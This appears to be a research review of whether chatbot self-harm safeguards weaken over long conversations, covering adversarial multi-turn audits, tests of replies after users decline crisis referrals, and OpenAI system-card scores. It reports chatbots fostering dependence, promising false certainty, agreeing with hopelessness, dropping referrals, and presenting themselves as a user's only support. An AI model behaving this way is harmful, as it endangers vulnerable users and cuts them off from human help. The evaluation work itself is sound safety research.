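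Someone with OCD may keep asking a chatbot whether a worrying thought means anything, because the relief from each reassurance fades. A friend might eventually point out the pattern, but a chatbot can go on reassuring indefinitely. A chatbot may also tell someone with depression who has cancelled every plan this month that rest is important, which is true for most tired people but bad advice for someone who is withdrawing from everyone. If the same person says that nothing will ever improve, a chatbot trying to be sympathetic can end up agreeing.

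The idea matters for self-harm safeguards because it describes how protection could decline without the chatbot breaking an obvious rule in any one reply. Each reply may look kind, and a filter that checks one reply at a time may find nothing to block.

For users with psychosis or mania, the harmful replies tended towards overt harm to others and stigma. For those with depression, OCD or insecure attachment, they tended towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance. When depressed users wanted the chatbot to treat their suffering as admirable, conversations shifted towards enabling self-harm. The team also ran conversations in which a psychologically healthy adult pursued the same six aims. These scored significantly lower for harm, so the chatbots were not simply giving poor replies to everyone.

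However, the design builds in part of this result. The profile for a depressed user seeking dependence includes an instruction to make the chatbot the simulated user's primary emotional support, and the judge model then looks for replies that encourage dependence. We should expect more of those replies with that profile than with the others. The audit shows that chatbots often go along with what a vulnerable person seems to want. But because a simulated user has no illness that could get worse, the idea that this amplifies anything in a real person is still a hypothesis.

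### What sets the time of the first failure

Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, measured how long a chatbot's safeguards last in a conversation. They tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 patient profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. In one version, the patient followed a fixed plan that began with everyday troubles and slowly moved towards difficult requests. In the other, the patient looked for signs of weakness in each reply and used them to push further.

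The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations under the fixed plan and in 88% under adaptive pressure. In conversations with a breach, the first one came at turn 9.21 on average under the fixed plan, but at turn 4.64 under adaptive pressure. When the patient adapted, DeepSeek-Chat's first breach came earliest, at turn 3.64 on average, and Gemini's came latest, at turn 6.25.

If the chance of a breach were the same at every turn, a total breach rate of 87 or 88% within 20 turns would put the average first breach slightly after turn 7. The average came later under the fixed plan, so the chance of a breach must have grown during the conversation, as expected when the plan saves its hardest requests for the end. It came earlier under adaptive pressure, which means the chance was highest near the start and then fell. Length alone would not produce that pattern, but it might still have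 had some effect that was hidden because the conversations most likely to fail had already ended, leaving the more resistant ones. The simulated patient's tactics clearly had a large influence on when the first breach occurred.

Most of the breaches did not concern self-harm. Promises of certainty, such as telling an anxious patient that everything would definitely be fine, made up 56.5% of breaches under the fixed plan and 48.5% under adaptive pressure. Taking on a professional role, such as therapist or case manager, accounted for another 20.5%, and encouraging an exclusive or dependent relationship for 12.1%. The other three categories, confirming harmful beliefs, giving direct medical advice, and approving of or encouraging self-harm, together made up less than a fifth.

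Cheng and colleagues describe the self-harm breaches as relatively infrequent but the most serious. The figure of 9.21 turns therefore mostly reflects when a chatbot first promised too much, and is not an estimate of when protection against suicide fails. The other categories still matter, because a false promise can hurt someone with panic disorder or OCD, and an exclusive relationship could keep a suicidal person from seeking help elsewhere. But none of the six categories covers a chatbot that stops recommending outside help, which was the failure in OpenAI's example.

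Salmani and Lewis studied far longer conversations, though about medical advice and weapons rather than suicide. They tested three open models, all small by current standards (the largest has 26 billion parameters). A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful request. They count every message from either side as one step, so their "depth 101" is the chatbot's 51st reply.

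The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% to 38–61% by the sixth reply, and to 15–44% after another 45 replies. Most of the decline came in the first six replies, when the share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model and the request. It fell by only another 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

The researchers kept scoring replies after the first unsafe one, so a constant failure rate over more turns cannot explain the decline. It is uncertain how far the result applies to self-harm, because developers train models specifically for suicide risk. The experiment used only two requests, so it shows that a steep decline can happen but not how common it is.

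### Differences between deployed products

Most of these experiments query a model directly, without the product built around it. The main exception is MIRROR-Eval, the test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI. They held 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the public interfaces of six products. Two were the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, the latter tested with three characters. The other four were general assistants running Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

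A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and the other with an explicit plan. A judge model marked every chatbot reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour and seven kinds of protective behaviour, and a reply could receive several marks.

Companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful marks per conversation and general assistants 5.0. The average for the assistants hides a wide spread, as the share of conversations with at least five harmful marks shows:

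| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0–92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were marked as harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations. Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harm. When the simulated person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps often responded without judgement, but their coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants.

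Six experts reviewed the definitions behind the marks, but the validation did not compare the marks given by the judge model, GPT-5.4, with human ones. The researchers acknowledge that using a single judge could favour some companies' models. Such a bias is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between companion apps and the safest assistants.

The main results are not evidence of erosion, however, because they compare products and levels of crisis rather than early and late replies. A companion app that receives 15 harmful marks in 20 turns may have been unsafe from its first reply. For a person at risk, the choice of product could matter more than the length of the conversation.

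### Length mixed with escalation

These tests are hard to interpret mainly because the simulated users escalate. By turn 10 of a SIM-VAIL conversation, the user has had ten chances to find an approach that works and may be asking the chatbot to accept something far more extreme than at turn 1. A worse reply at turn 10 could be caused by the nine earlier turns or by the harder message. The definition of erosion requires the present risk to be equal at both turns, but it usually differs in these conversations.

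MIRROR-Eval shows how large the effect of severity can be. All its conversations had the same number of turns, but in half of them the simulated user had a suicide plan. Grok's share of conversations with at least five harmful marks was 65% without a plan and 100% with one, while GPT-5.5's share fell from 23.3% to 10%. If a user moved from vague thoughts to a plan during a single conversation, Grok's safeguards would seem to erode and GPT-5.5's would seem to improve, even if the number of turns had no effect on either. MIRROR-Eval cautions that the judge model may also react more strongly to explicit messages, which would exaggerate Grok's rise.

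Salmani and Lewis offer the best evidence that escalation alone does not explain the decline in protection. In the later part of their long conversations, a safety classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have recovered. Something earlier in the conversation, perhaps the chatbot's own concessions, was apparently making them worse. But a mildly worded message can still pursue a dangerous goal, and the number of turns, repeated requests and earlier replies all increased together. Salmani and Lewis therefore attribute the decline to sustained persistence and do not claim that length caused it. In the SIM-VAIL team's message-rewriting experiments, a calmer message from either side led to safer replies, which is also compatible with both the latest message and the history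 having an effect.

A fixed script can remove some of this ambiguity, as in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, where the simulated user met every referral with a standardised refusal. But scripting also makes the conversation less realistic. Peart and colleagues, who also scripted the user's side, point out that when a chatbot asked how their user was feeling, the next message returned to the task without answering. A real person might have answered, and the conversation might have gone better.

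The rule for ending a conversation can also make protection appear to decline. If a chatbot gives bad replies at random, with no trend, and the researcher stops each conversation at the first one, every conversation that ends early ends on its worst score. The chatbot's replies then appear to get worse as the conversation goes on.

SIM-VAIL used a rule of this kind. To sort the trajectories, the team filled in missing turns by repeating the last score, which would prolong any such artefact. The statistical test for turn number probably also included filled-in or added turns. Degrees of freedom cannot exceed the number of observations, yet the test has a reported 7,289 and the original conversations contained only 6,329 turns.

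Weilnhammer and colleagues checked whether stopping conversations early affected their results. They continued 766 conversations to the full ten turns, which raised the average score for concerning behaviour by 5.4% and left 83.5% of conversations in the same trajectory group. If the final bad replies had been chance events, many conversations should have appeared to recover when continued. Few changed group, so the rise over ten turns is probably real, whatever its cause. *The Slow Drift of Support* reports no such check, and because its conversations all stop at the first breach, it cannot show whether a chatbot would have recovered on the next turn.

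### Missing safeguards and short conversations

Most of the audits test models without the safeguards around them, so their failure rates may be too high. The rates could also be too low, because the audits leave out persistent memory and any design choices meant to keep people talking. The results for Character.AI and Replika show that a finished product can be very unsafe, but not whether the model or the product design is responsible.

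Tests of 10 or 20 turns are also very short. A talkative user can get through that many in an evening, and Peart and colleagues note that real conversations can run to thousands of turns over several weeks. A decline measured over ten turns may not continue at the same rate, since the results of Salmani and Lewis suggest that protection can fall steeply at first and then much more slowly.

The short tests may also measure something different from the decline OpenAI described. When a chatbot's safeguards fail at turn 5 under clever pressure, the length of the conversation is unlikely to be the cause.

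Not every change over a conversation means less protection. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model, and found that after seven turns it was only 16% as likely as at the first turn to invite the user to keep talking. Someone in crisis could experience that as rejection, but it could also keep the chatbot from becoming a substitute for other people. Whether it is a loss of protection depends on whether the reply still recognises the danger and directs the person to help. Peart and colleagues also cite multi-turn evidence that acknowledgement of suicide risk became more likely after several disclosures.

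### How close any study comes to the three-condition test

None of these studies meets the three-condition test, which compares replies to the same message in a fresh chat, after a long neutral history and after an equally long intimate one. Several include part of it:

| Study | Same message with no history | Comparison of different histories | Scores the written reply | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
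| Weilnhammer and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 10 turns |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 20 turns |
| MIRROR-Eval | No | No | Yes | 20 turns |
| Salmani and Lewis | No | No | Yes | 51 replies |
| Peart and colleagues | No | Partly | Yes | 25 turns (only the reply at turn 21 scored) |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 5 turns |
| Kalinich and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | 1,500 speaker turns |

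Liu and colleagues compared messages sent alone with the same messages sent in live five-turn conversations, using the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The chatbots gave appropriate help in time in 10 of 24 cases when each message stood alone and in 12 of 24 live conversations. That difference is well within chance, and the earlier messages in the conversations contained real warning signs that should have made the chatbots more careful. Five turns are also too few to test what happens in a long conversation.

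In one condition, Peart and colleagues put all the signs of distress in a single message after 20 turns of neutral talk. They did not also send that message in a fresh chat, so their experiment cannot show whether the neutral talk had already weakened the reply. Adding that condition would give a direct estimate of the effect of conversation length.

Kalinich and colleagues come closest to testing whether protection declines over a conversation, because they varied the conversation around the same statements. They registered their plan in advance and gave the same task to 49 models and eight clinicians. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model or clinician misses suicidal statements or raises false alarms.

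The clinicians averaged 0.86 both with no preceding conversation and after 200 speaker turns. The models' scores fell as conversations got longer in every model family, including among the larger and newer models, which did better overall. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, so a safeguard can get worse over a conversation and remain better than the human comparison, at least at spotting suicidal statements.

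The largest drop came after adversarial conversation. SIM-VAIL, *The Slow Drift of Support* and the experiments by Salmani and Lewis all used simulated users who were trying to make the chatbot fail, so these studies probably tested the kind of history that does the most damage. A long, friendly conversation about work and family might do much less. But this inference is based on how well models classify statements, not on the replies they write.

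Researchers could narrow the gap with existing data. MIRROR-Eval includes ratings of the severity of every user message and the quality of every reply, and its dataset is available for verified research. Researchers could compare the replies to equally severe messages near the beginning and end of the 20 turns. This would not isolate the effect of length, because the earlier content would still differ, but it would make it much easier to distinguish the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more dangerous one.

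## What chatbots do when a person declines help

In OpenAI's example, a chatbot points a suicidal person to a hotline and gives a worse answer many messages later. A chatbot can also stop recommending help in its next reply if the person declines, as many people do. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports that 70% of those who complete the self-test on the Dutch suicide helpline's website score as having severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

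### Ten refusals and a change of subject

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (October 2026), Subigya Nepal of the University of Virginia and three colleagues in San Diego tested how chatbots respond when users decline help. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each.

Every conversation opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. Five expressed a wish to be dead (passive ideation), five thoughts of killing oneself (active ideation), and five an intent to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, usually by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot or did not want to talk to anyone else. The user refused up to ten times, stopping once a reply contained no referral. The user then asked to change the subject and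 sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The main measure was persistence, the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. The researchers counted even a passing mention of a crisis line as a referral.

In 99.7% of conversations the chatbot's first reply contained a referral, as California's law now requires of companion chatbots, and nearly all first referrals named a specific service. The chatbots differed in how long they kept giving referrals after the person declined help. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01. Eight chatbots dropped the referral at the first refusal at least half the time, but in 27.4% of all conversations the chatbot still gave a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

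These results for seven of the chatbots show how differently they behaved (the first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, the last two are shares of replies):

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety after a refusal | Offered to keep talking after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
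| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 97.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Chatbots with low persistence scores can still differ in important ways. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both dropped the referral early, and Claude did so at the first refusal in at least 148 of its 150 conversations. But Claude always asked about the user's safety, and in three-quarters of conversations it recommended outside help again after the subject changed. DeepSeek almost never recommended it again.

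The seriousness of the disclosure affected persistence less than the choice of chatbot did. Mean persistence was 3.01 refusals after passive ideation, 3.30 after active ideation and 4.27 after a statement of intent. Seriousness had a stronger effect on whether the chatbot returned to the referral after the change of subject. Chatbots did so in 40.0% of conversations that began with passive ideation and 68.4% of those that began with a statement of intent.

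### Newer versions, and chatbots that offer themselves as support

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in all five pairs the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. In both Claude pairs, the older version's persistence was already near zero, so it could not fall much. The small drop in the Gemini pair was partly due to blank replies, which the researchers counted as replies without a referral. When they excluded those conversations, mean persistence was 10.00 for the older version and 9.75 for the newer one.

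Results on other measures were mixed. The newer Claude Opus returned to the referral after the change of subject in 76.0% of conversations, up from 58.7%, and GPT-6 Sol did so slightly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is good evidence that a new release can be less persistent than the one it replaces, but weak evidence that chatbots in general are getting worse at handling suicidal users.

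Chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. The rank correlation between persistence in referring and this behaviour was −0.80 across the 17 chatbots, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines after the user's disclosure. When the user said they would rather keep talking to it, it answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about safety in the same reply but didn't mention anyone else the user could turn to.

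This finding depends on a fairly subjective judgement by a model, Grok 4.3. In a sample of 200 replies, Grok 4.3 classed 35% as presenting the chatbot as the user's support, while Claude Opus 5, given the same instructions, classed only 14.5% that way. The exact rates are therefore uncertain. The correlation was nearly as strong (−0.74) when the researchers looked only at replies to the first refusal, so differences in the length of the refusal phase do not fully explain it.

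The chatbots almost never asked why the user did not want help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. The chatbots that kept recommending help mostly reworded the recommendation, and the others stopped making it.

### A change at the second turn

In this experiment, the user first refused help at turn 2, and many of the chatbots then dropped their referral. Only one exchange had taken place before the refusal, so a crowded context window or weeks of growing rapport cannot explain the change. The user had declined the help offered but had said nothing to suggest that the danger had passed.

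The study does not strictly measure erosion, which requires comparing replies to the same message with and without a history. Here, the simulated user makes a disclosure at turn 1 and declines help at turn 2. Researchers could measure erosion by having the user repeat the original disclosure after declining help, then comparing the reply with one from a fresh chat. The study also covers only referral, which is one part of a protective response. Most of the chatbots that stopped referring still recognised the risk and asked about it, and the simulated user never requested dangerous help.

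The result still matters for explaining failures late in long conversations. Suppose that Dana, the invented user who disclosed suicidal thoughts at turn 10, had told the chatbot at turn 11 that she did not want to call anyone. If it then failed to offer a crisis line at turn 400, the cause might be that refusal rather than the hundreds of turns after it. A test of length would need to place the same disclosure and refusal at the start of one conversation and after a long neutral history in another, which Nepal and colleagues did not do.

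The simulated user was also unusually unresponsive. It had no age or circumstances and almost never answered a question. When a chatbot asked what made calling difficult, the simulated user gave another stock refusal if the reply also contained a referral, and changed the subject if it did not. A real person might have explained or relented. The researchers also tested the models without system prompts or the software around them, so the finished products may respond differently.

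### When the chatbot withdraws from the conversation

A chatbot can also keep suggesting that a person talk to someone else while becoming less likely to invite further conversation itself. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* found this change in the open model OLMo-2-32b.

In that study, 43 therapists and trainees in the United States played up to five fictional clients. Each client made seven statements, each revealing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness, a psychiatric hospital stay or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants reworded the statements, sent them one at a time and checked 829 replies for five features that clinicians consider basic to a good response.

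Only 14% of the replies invited the client to say more about the problem. When the client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was already low, at about 5%, if the disclosure came at turn 1, and was 0.8% if it came at turn 7. But the odds that a reply explicitly acknowledged the risk rose by 62% for roughly every two turns. Nearly all replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific service.

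OLMo-2-32b therefore got better at recognising danger as the disclosures accumulated, but worse at keeping the person talking. Among the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash comes closest to this pattern, as it kept referring the user elsewhere and hardly ever offered to continue the conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro offered to stay in the conversation but stopped referring the user elsewhere.

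Clinicians who studied OLMo-2-32b argue that a chatbot's withdrawal is itself a hazard, because someone who confided in it to avoid being judged may feel dismissed and become less willing to seek help. That is plausible, but they did not measure the effect on anyone at risk. Their design also cannot separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more disclosed risk factors, and it covers only one older model and five orderings of the disclosures.

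### How persistent a chatbot should be

No one has established how many times a chatbot should refer someone who declines help. The closest guidance comes from courses that train ordinary people to help someone who is suicidal. Mental Health First Aid International's *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (2021) advises helpers to keep encouraging a reluctant person to see a professional, and to call a mental health centre or crisis line for advice if the person refuses. In another programme, QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), the wallet card in QPR Institute's *QPR for Suicide Prevention* tells helpers to listen carefully before offering to find help. It adds, "Don't try to do everything yourself. Get others involved."

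On this advice, it is a mistake to drop the subject after one refusal or to become the person's only support. The advice does not favour repeating the offer mechanically either. Mental Health First Aid International warns against arguing with the person about their suicidal thoughts, and suggests a helpline for someone who does not want to talk face to face, which adapts the offer to the objection. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, the "persuade" step teaches active listening and attention to the person's problems. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept up the referral through ten refusals but did little of this listening, asking about safety in only 2% of its replies.

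It can be reasonable for a chatbot to stop repeating a recommendation to get help, because a person who hears it ten times may close the chat and then have no one talking to them. The chatbot could accept a refusal for the moment and return to the subject later, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did, but the person may leave before it does.

Mental Health First Aid International recommends asking directly about safety, including plans, timing and past attempts, because the answers determine how urgently a helper must act. These questions do not connect the person with anyone, and they can become a burden. For *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) surveyed 41 suicide-prevention professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal. Among those who had been suicidal, 85% thought it important for helpers to remember that too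 many questions can provoke anxiety, compared with 69% of the professionals. After the subject changed to medieval life, GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies. It is unknown whether a suicidal person would find that caring or exhausting.

Asking about obstacles has some experimental support, though it predates today's chatbots. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a trial on Koko, a peer-support app. Software flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis and showed them all a list of crisis services. It also asked users in the treatment group how likely they were to use the list. Reluctant users could choose a reason from a menu and read a short reply. For example, someone afraid that a call would bring the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

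In a follow-up survey several hours later, reported use of crisis services was 23% higher in the treatment group. But only 41.3% of people answered, their use of services was self-reported, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko. One of the most common reasons for reluctance was that people "just want to chat". Nepal's simulated user kept telling the chatbots something very similar. A chatbot that offers unlimited conversation may satisfy that wish so well that the person sees no need to contact anyone else.

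The Dutch trial was less encouraging. Van der Burgt randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. Both groups could state their main obstacle to contacting it. One group then received a message tailored to that obstacle, and the other received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second used the link to the helpline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message raised people's stated likelihood of getting in touch later from 2.55 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. Because both groups answered the question about obstacles, the trial tested only the tailored reply and cannot show whether asking the question helps.

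Guidance for laypeople also assumes that the helper can do something else when persuasion fails. A friend can call a crisis service or sit with the person, and Mental Health First Aid International advises making sure that someone close to a reluctant adolescent knows about the situation. A chatbot can usually only keep talking, unless the user has set up something like OpenAI's trusted-contact feature. Its words therefore matter more, but repeating them cannot replace the step a human helper would take next. The guidance rests on expert consensus, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, rather than on trials of what prevents suicide.

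After a first refusal, the most defensible reply would probably be for the chatbot to stay in the conversation, check whether the person is in immediate danger, ask what makes contacting someone difficult, and offer an alternative that addresses that difficulty. It would raise the referral again later, or sooner if the person disclosed a plan. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that combined persistence, attention to safety, openness about its limits, and questions about obstacles to seeking help.

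No one has tested whether such a reply would lead more people to get help. Nepal and colleagues measured chatbots' replies to scripted messages, so a higher persistence score shows that a chatbot repeats its advice, but not whether people are more likely to take it. A trial could test this by randomly assigning consenting users to different responses after a refusal and later asking whether they had contacted anyone, as the Koko trial did.

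## What developers' own tests of long conversations show

Outside researchers usually have to simulate distressed users. A chatbot's developer can also test its models on real conversations, including ones in which earlier models replied badly, and compare the scores with what happens after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from such tests. The scores rise and fall considerably from one model to the next, but the published results do not include a comparison of replies to the same message with and without a long conversation before it.

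### Hard cases and live traffic

OpenAI publishes most of its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Its main set of hard cases, the Production Benchmarks, is based on examples from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these cases as typically very long conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models". The new model receives the transcript, including the bad replies, and writes the next reply. A judge model then checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that do not.

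These tests show whether a model can return to safe behaviour after a lapse, which matters once a chatbot has given a bad answer. They show less about how the first lapse happens, because the researchers inserted it into the conversation.

OpenAI builds the test set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. This selection can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of risky messages, but on different ones. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model would pass 0% and the second 100%, although the two are equally safe.

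Live measurements estimate how often bad replies occur in actual use. Before a full release, OpenAI gives a new model to some users and compares its replies with those of the current model. The rate of bad replies is hard to measure because the relevant messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in every 10,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. In 10,000 messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would find four or five real cases and about ten false ones. Small changes in the detector can therefore shift the estimate considerably.

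### The results of October 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two months after the company admitted that its safeguards could weaken, compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with a 3 October update. Scores on the Production Benchmarks rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for self-harm instructions, which means the failure rate fell by nearly half in both categories.

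Scores rose far more in two new categories, from 27.3% to 92.6% for signs of psychosis or mania and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI created those tests for the October update, while the self-harm tests already existed when the August model came out. The new tests are therefore the most likely to exaggerate the improvement in the way described above.

OpenAI also tested its latest models on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because a model was likely to fail, and estimated that the models "maintained over 95% reliability". OpenAI did not specify in its post whether this means 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. The difference is large. If 5% of replies failed independently, a conversation with ten risky messages would have about a 40% chance of at least one bad reply.

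The figure also doesn't show that erosion had stopped, because OpenAI gave no score for short conversations at the same level of risk. On another set of more than 1,000 hard self-harm conversations, the October model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Because the two sets contain different material, the higher score on long conversations doesn't mean that longer conversations improve compliance.

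A chart in the same post covers long conversations in which the user asks for self-harm instructions. In the caption, OpenAI calls the October model safer and says that "its safety holds up better over long conversations". OpenAI is claiming that erosion had lessened, but not that it had stopped. The claim also concerns requests for instructions, whereas the failure OpenAI described in August began with a person disclosing suicidal intent.

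Clinicians gave OpenAI some independent support when they compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult self-harm and suicide conversations and found 52% fewer undesired answers. However, across OpenAI's mental health reviews, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time if each rejected half the replies. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* points out that there is not always a consensus on how to reply well to someone in crisis.

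This kind of disagreement makes the comparison noisier but doesn't obviously favor the new model, so the improvement over GPT-4o is probably real. The absolute scores are less reliable, because a compliance rate of 91% measures agreement with OpenAI's written standard, and clinicians might well reject some of the replies that passed.

### Later models and changing tests

Part of the October improvement was missing from the next system card, published 16 days later. OpenAI now gave the August and October versions the same score for self-harm intent, 89.3%, after reporting a gap of almost six points in the previous card. The October version still scored higher on self-harm instructions, at 94.3% compared with 85.8% for August. OpenAI did not explain the change in the intent scores, but a revision of the test or the judge model could have caused it. GPT-5.1 Instant, the version that usually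 answers without much reasoning first, scored slightly better than the October model in both categories, with 90.9% for intent and 95.0% for instructions.

By April 2026 OpenAI had replaced the separate scores for intent and instructions with a single self-harm score, ending the series that began in October. It was also reporting a second test, in which a simulated user responds to the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that these conversations can take different paths and may expose problems that appear only over long exchanges. The judge model checks every reply in this test, but only the last one in the older test.

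This change makes the test more relevant to erosion. Among the models that reason before answering, the self-harm score at first improved, from 90.4% for GPT-5.1 to 95.5% for GPT-5.2 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. Then it fell. In each of four consecutive comparisons in 2026, the new model scored below the one it followed:

| System card | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 97.7% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 93.7% (GPT-5.5) |
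| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 92.4% (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 91.3% (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
| GPT-5.6, July | 86.8% (GPT-5.5) | 85.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-5.6 update, August | 96.7% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June version) | 90.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August version) |

The differences in May and July are small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the two models largely comparable. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes the August drop as a statistically significant regression. The share of replies that broke the self-harm policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing its live measurements.

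Terra, a cheaper model released alongside Sol in July, did not show the same decline, scoring 94.7%. GPT-5.5 Instant improved from 85.2% after its May update to 96.7% after its June update. OpenAI can therefore fix weak performance in these conversations within weeks, but the problem can return with the next release.

The scores do not form a reliable trend across the whole year. GPT-5.5 scored 93.7% in April and 86.8% in July, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in May and 83.9% in August. The August card lists later updates to GPT-5.5 Instant separately, so a change in the test is more likely than a change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that policies, judge models and datasets change over time, and that scores from other cards are generally not directly comparable.

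Even a single table may mix scores from different versions of the test. The July scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 matched April's to the third decimal place, while GPT-5.5's score was seven points lower. OpenAI may have copied the older scores without running those models again. If so, the fall from 97.7% for GPT-5.4 to 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol overstates how much the models differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all safety evaluations. Given how Sol had scored on self-harm, this is only modest reassurance. Astra also improved significantly in conversations about self-harm or violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. These gains are relevant to missed accumulation, since the model has to combine hints from several messages, but they do not show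 whether its response to an open disclosure weakens over time.

OpenAI found no significant difference between the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and their GPT-5.6 counterparts in conversations with simulated users. Yet in the experiment by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna stopped recommending outside help much sooner than GPT-5.6 Luna did. Both findings can be correct. The blogger thezvi observes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's measures record only whether the model violated a policy. A kind reply that no longer mentions outside help may not violate one, so a chatbot can become much less persistent in recommending such help without scoring worse.

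In October OpenAI added another test, MentalHealthBench. It appears alongside the simulated conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the 17th, so the scores in the table are for models that are no longer OpenAI's newest.

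### When tests and live measurements disagree

Despite the August regression, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm while trying the model on real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. It had reported a similar disparity for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on the offline test for psychosis and mania, but early live measurements suggested a slight improvement.

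One explanation is that the offline tests are too unlike ordinary use. The simulated users try to make the chatbot fail, which most people don't do, and a model that gets worse under that pressure may be no worse with everyone else. OpenAI also runs its offline tests without the finished product's surrounding safeguards, which might catch some of the bad replies.

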